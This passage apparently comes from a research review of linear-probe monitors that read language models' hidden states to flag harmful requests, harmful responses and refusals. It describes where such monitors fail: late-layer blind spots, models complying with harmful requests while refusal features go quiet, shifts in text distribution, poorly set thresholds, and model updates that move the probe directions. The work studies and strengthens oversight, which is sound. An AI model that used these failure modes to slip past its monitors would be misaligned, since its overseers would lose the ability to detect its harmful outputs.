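In Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, the features that affected refusal ranged from layer 9 to layer 25, the last of its 26 layers. These features can become less active when a model complies with a harmful request, so a monitor that reads only active features may miss why the model complied.

The late layers work only on what earlier layers have computed, so the mid-layer states of all the tokens determine the model's output. But a linear probe on those states may not be able to predict that output. In Feucht and colleagues' work on month questions, for example, edits could change the answer several layers before probes could find it.

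When a model writes text, the blind spot is brief because each chosen token becomes part of the input and passes through the monitored layer at the next step. If the late layers select "Sorry" as the first word, a monitor at layer 23 may not detect this in advance, but it can read "Sorry" one token later.

That delay hardly matters for a monitor that follows a long response. Guan and colleagues' best streaming probe averages its scores over 16 tokens and typically raises its first alarm 14% of the way through a harmful response. The delay matters more if a single token triggers an action, or if the monitor reads only the end of the prompt, as Duan's probes do, and so never sees the response.

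A monitor at the final layer can recover a choice between two particular tokens exactly, but the output probabilities contain the same information, so no probe is needed. A linear probe on the final state isn't guaranteed to recover a broader property, such as whether the whole response will be harmful.

The best layer to read also depends on what the monitor should detect. A probe for harmful requests can be right at layer 23 whatever the model does next, because the request doesn't change. A probe for refusal has to predict the model's behaviour, which later layers can change. One could test whether a later monitor helps by training refusal probes before and after layers 29 to 35 of Qwen3-8B and comparing them on prompts where those layers change the outcome. None of these studies made that comparison.

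### One layer or several

A monitor that reads two layers can detect what the layers between them have added. If $h_a$ and $h_b$ are the states at an earlier and a later layer, a linear probe on both computes

$$w_a\cdot h_a+w_b\cdot h_b=(w_a+w_b)\cdot h_a+w_b\cdot(h_b-h_a).$$

The last term measures the change directly, so a probe on layers 23 and 35 could respond to a late change even if the layer-35 state alone looked ordinary. However, it would have twice as many weights to learn as a probe on one layer.

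Subhnil and colleagues tested combinations of two, three, five and eight adjacent layers around layer 23. They chose two because adding a third changed the score by less than the uncertainty. The second layer added nothing measurable either. AUROC was 0.725 with two layers and 0.726 with one in the smaller model, and 0.715 with two and 0.712 with one in the larger model. Adjacent layers have very similar states, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from combining a middle layer with a late one.

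Another experiment combined layers 19 to 24 to distinguish problems beyond the model's ability from derailed solutions. A classifier on the hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.58 in the smaller model and 0.65 in the larger one. The best classifier without hidden states did better, at 0.62 and 0.67. Preprocessing may have weakened the hidden-state classifier, because it set negative values to zero, made each coordinate binary and kept only 256 directions. A classifier on transcoder features from the same six layers reached 0.67 and 0.72, so the form of the input affected performance even when the layers were the same.

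*GRADE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines one number from every layer to predict whether a model can answer a question. The number is the effective dimension of a gradient, which indicates how the layer's weights would have to change, divided by the effective dimension of the layer's internal MLP activations. The version that works before the model responds gave the best result in 19 of 36 comparisons, but it needs a backward pass through the network. It also differs from ordinary probes both in what it measures and in how many layers it reads, so the improvement can't be attributed to combining layers.

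That study also shows that using the dimension of the activations as a warning sign is a problem because it correlates with input length. Among questions that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong even with retrieved documents, the correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.18 for the ratio that Wang and colleagues use.

### Failures with the layer held fixed

The design of Guan and colleagues makes it possible to see how much a monitor's accuracy can vary without any change of depth. All four of their probes read layer 48, but they combine the tokens differently:

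- The mean probe averages all the states.
- The last-token probe uses one state.
- The rolling probe scores each token, averages the scores over windows of 16 tokens and takes the highest average.
- The attention probe learns how much weight to give each token.

The designs come from earlier work by McKenzie and colleagues.

Guan and colleagues trained the probes on 20,000 labelled responses and tested them on responses by Qwen2.5-32B itself. They then fed the responses of two smaller models through Qwen2.5-32B and applied the same probes. Qwen3Guard, a separate 4-billion-parameter model that reads only the text, serves as a comparison. The table gives false alarms as the share of safe responses that triggered at least one alarm while the text was appearing.

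| Monitor | AUROC, own responses | AUROC, Qwen2.5-1.5B responses | AUROC, Qwen3-4B responses | Harmful responses caught while streaming | False alarms while streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.982 | 0.844 | 0.784 | 91% | 8.1% |
| Last token | 0.972 | 0.917 | 0.783 | 62% | 14.5% |
| Rolling | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.887 | 91% | 1.7% |
| Attention | 0.965 | 0.935 | 0.722 | 82% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 0.978 | 0.916 | 95% | 5.8% |

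The four probes' scores are within 0.017 of one another on the model's own complete responses, but differ by up to 0.165 on the other models' responses. Some of the probes' decline on those responses may come from harder examples, since Qwen3Guard's score also fell. But on the Qwen3-4B responses, the mean probe's score fell by 0.198, compared with 0.080 for Qwen3Guard. The probes also processed Qwen3-4B's hidden reasoning, which Qwen3Guard didn't receive. The shift in the kind of text lowered the probes' scores by more than most of the late-layer losses in earlier sections.

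Setting the threshold caused further errors. Guan and colleagues aimed for false alarms on 5% of complete safe responses, but the four probes had false-alarm rates between 10% and 19% on the test set. They chose the thresholds using only 51 safe responses, so a single response changes the estimated rate by about two percentage points.

Probes remain attractive because they need so little compute. A text monitor with $P$ parameters needs about $2P$ operations per token, whereas the rolling probe needs about $2H$ for a state with $H$ coordinates. For $P$ = 4 billion and $H$ = 5,120, the ratio is about 780,000, close to the 760,000 that Guan and colleagues calculate from the measured text lengths. This advantage disappears if the monitor first has to run another model's text through a 32-billion-parameter network.

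A probe can also read the wrong token position by accident. Subhnil and colleagues discovered that their software had read states up to 512 tokens before the intended position. In about half the solutions, the state for the last step came from an earlier step. They didn't recompute the results, so some of what their probes missed may have been written after the position they read.

Prompt format can also influence the choice of layer. Lee and colleagues warn that an early peak in the separation between harmful and harmless prompts may reflect the input format rather than the representation behind a refusal. The separation was weak at the first token and strong at the last token or in an average over all tokens. They matched the prompts for length but took the harmful and harmless ones from different collections, so differences in style could still contribute to the separation.

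Prompt content can dominate the last layer too. In an illustrative plot by Wang and colleagues, final-layer states cluster by whether the prompt included retrieved documents, but not by whether the answer was correct. The plot uses t-SNE, which arranges points mainly by their nearest neighbours, so it gives evidence of what dominates the states but not of what a linear probe can read from them.

A linear probe may also miss combinations of properties. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add higher-order terms to a probe's score. With the first of them, the score for an averaged state $z$ is

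$$s=b+w\cdot z+\sum_r\lambda_r(u_r\cdot z)^2,$$

where the squared terms allow pairs of coordinates to count jointly. The monitor computes them only if the linear score leaves it uncertain. In tests at 16 layers across four models, these probes improved accuracy by up to 10% over linear probes, but only for particular categories of harmful prompt in some of the models. Where that happens, a different layer may be unnecessary.

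### Monitors after a model update

A monitor can also fail because the model has changed since the monitor was trained. Duan trained linear probes to detect harmfulness, high-stakes situations, personal information, and prompts a model should refuse, then applied them without retraining to updated versions of the same models.

Quantisation, which stores a model's weights or activations at lower precision, lowered the median AUROC by only 0.002 to 0.006, and about 2% of the probes lost 0.05 or more. Fine-tuning with small added weight matrices lowered the median by 0.037 to 0.057, and between 43% and 54% of the probes lost at least 0.05. Fine-tuning reduced accuracy at most depths. The most damaging form trains the added matrices on top of a quantised model. Its effect was worst around the middle layers, so monitors near the output were not the most vulnerable.

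Personal-information probes had a large drop in score in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for refusal probes. Duan treats this as a difference between monitoring tasks, but the rate of large drops also varies with the probes' starting scores.

| Probe | Median AUROC before the update | Share losing at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21% |
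| Refusal | 0.993 | 8% |

The refusal probes may look more stable partly because AUROC can stay close to 1 despite a moderate loss, as in Hai and Li's easy test.

AUROC also understates the practical loss. For high-stakes situations, the median AUROC fell by 0.014, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share of cases the monitor caught fell by 12 percentage points. When false alarms must be rare, the few safe texts with the highest scores set the monitor's threshold, and those texts have little influence on AUROC.

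New probes trained on the updated states recovered most of the lost accuracy. The information was still linearly readable, but the direction that carried it had moved. In a smaller set of tests, realigning the updated states with the original ones repaired all 111 probes that needed it, without new labels.
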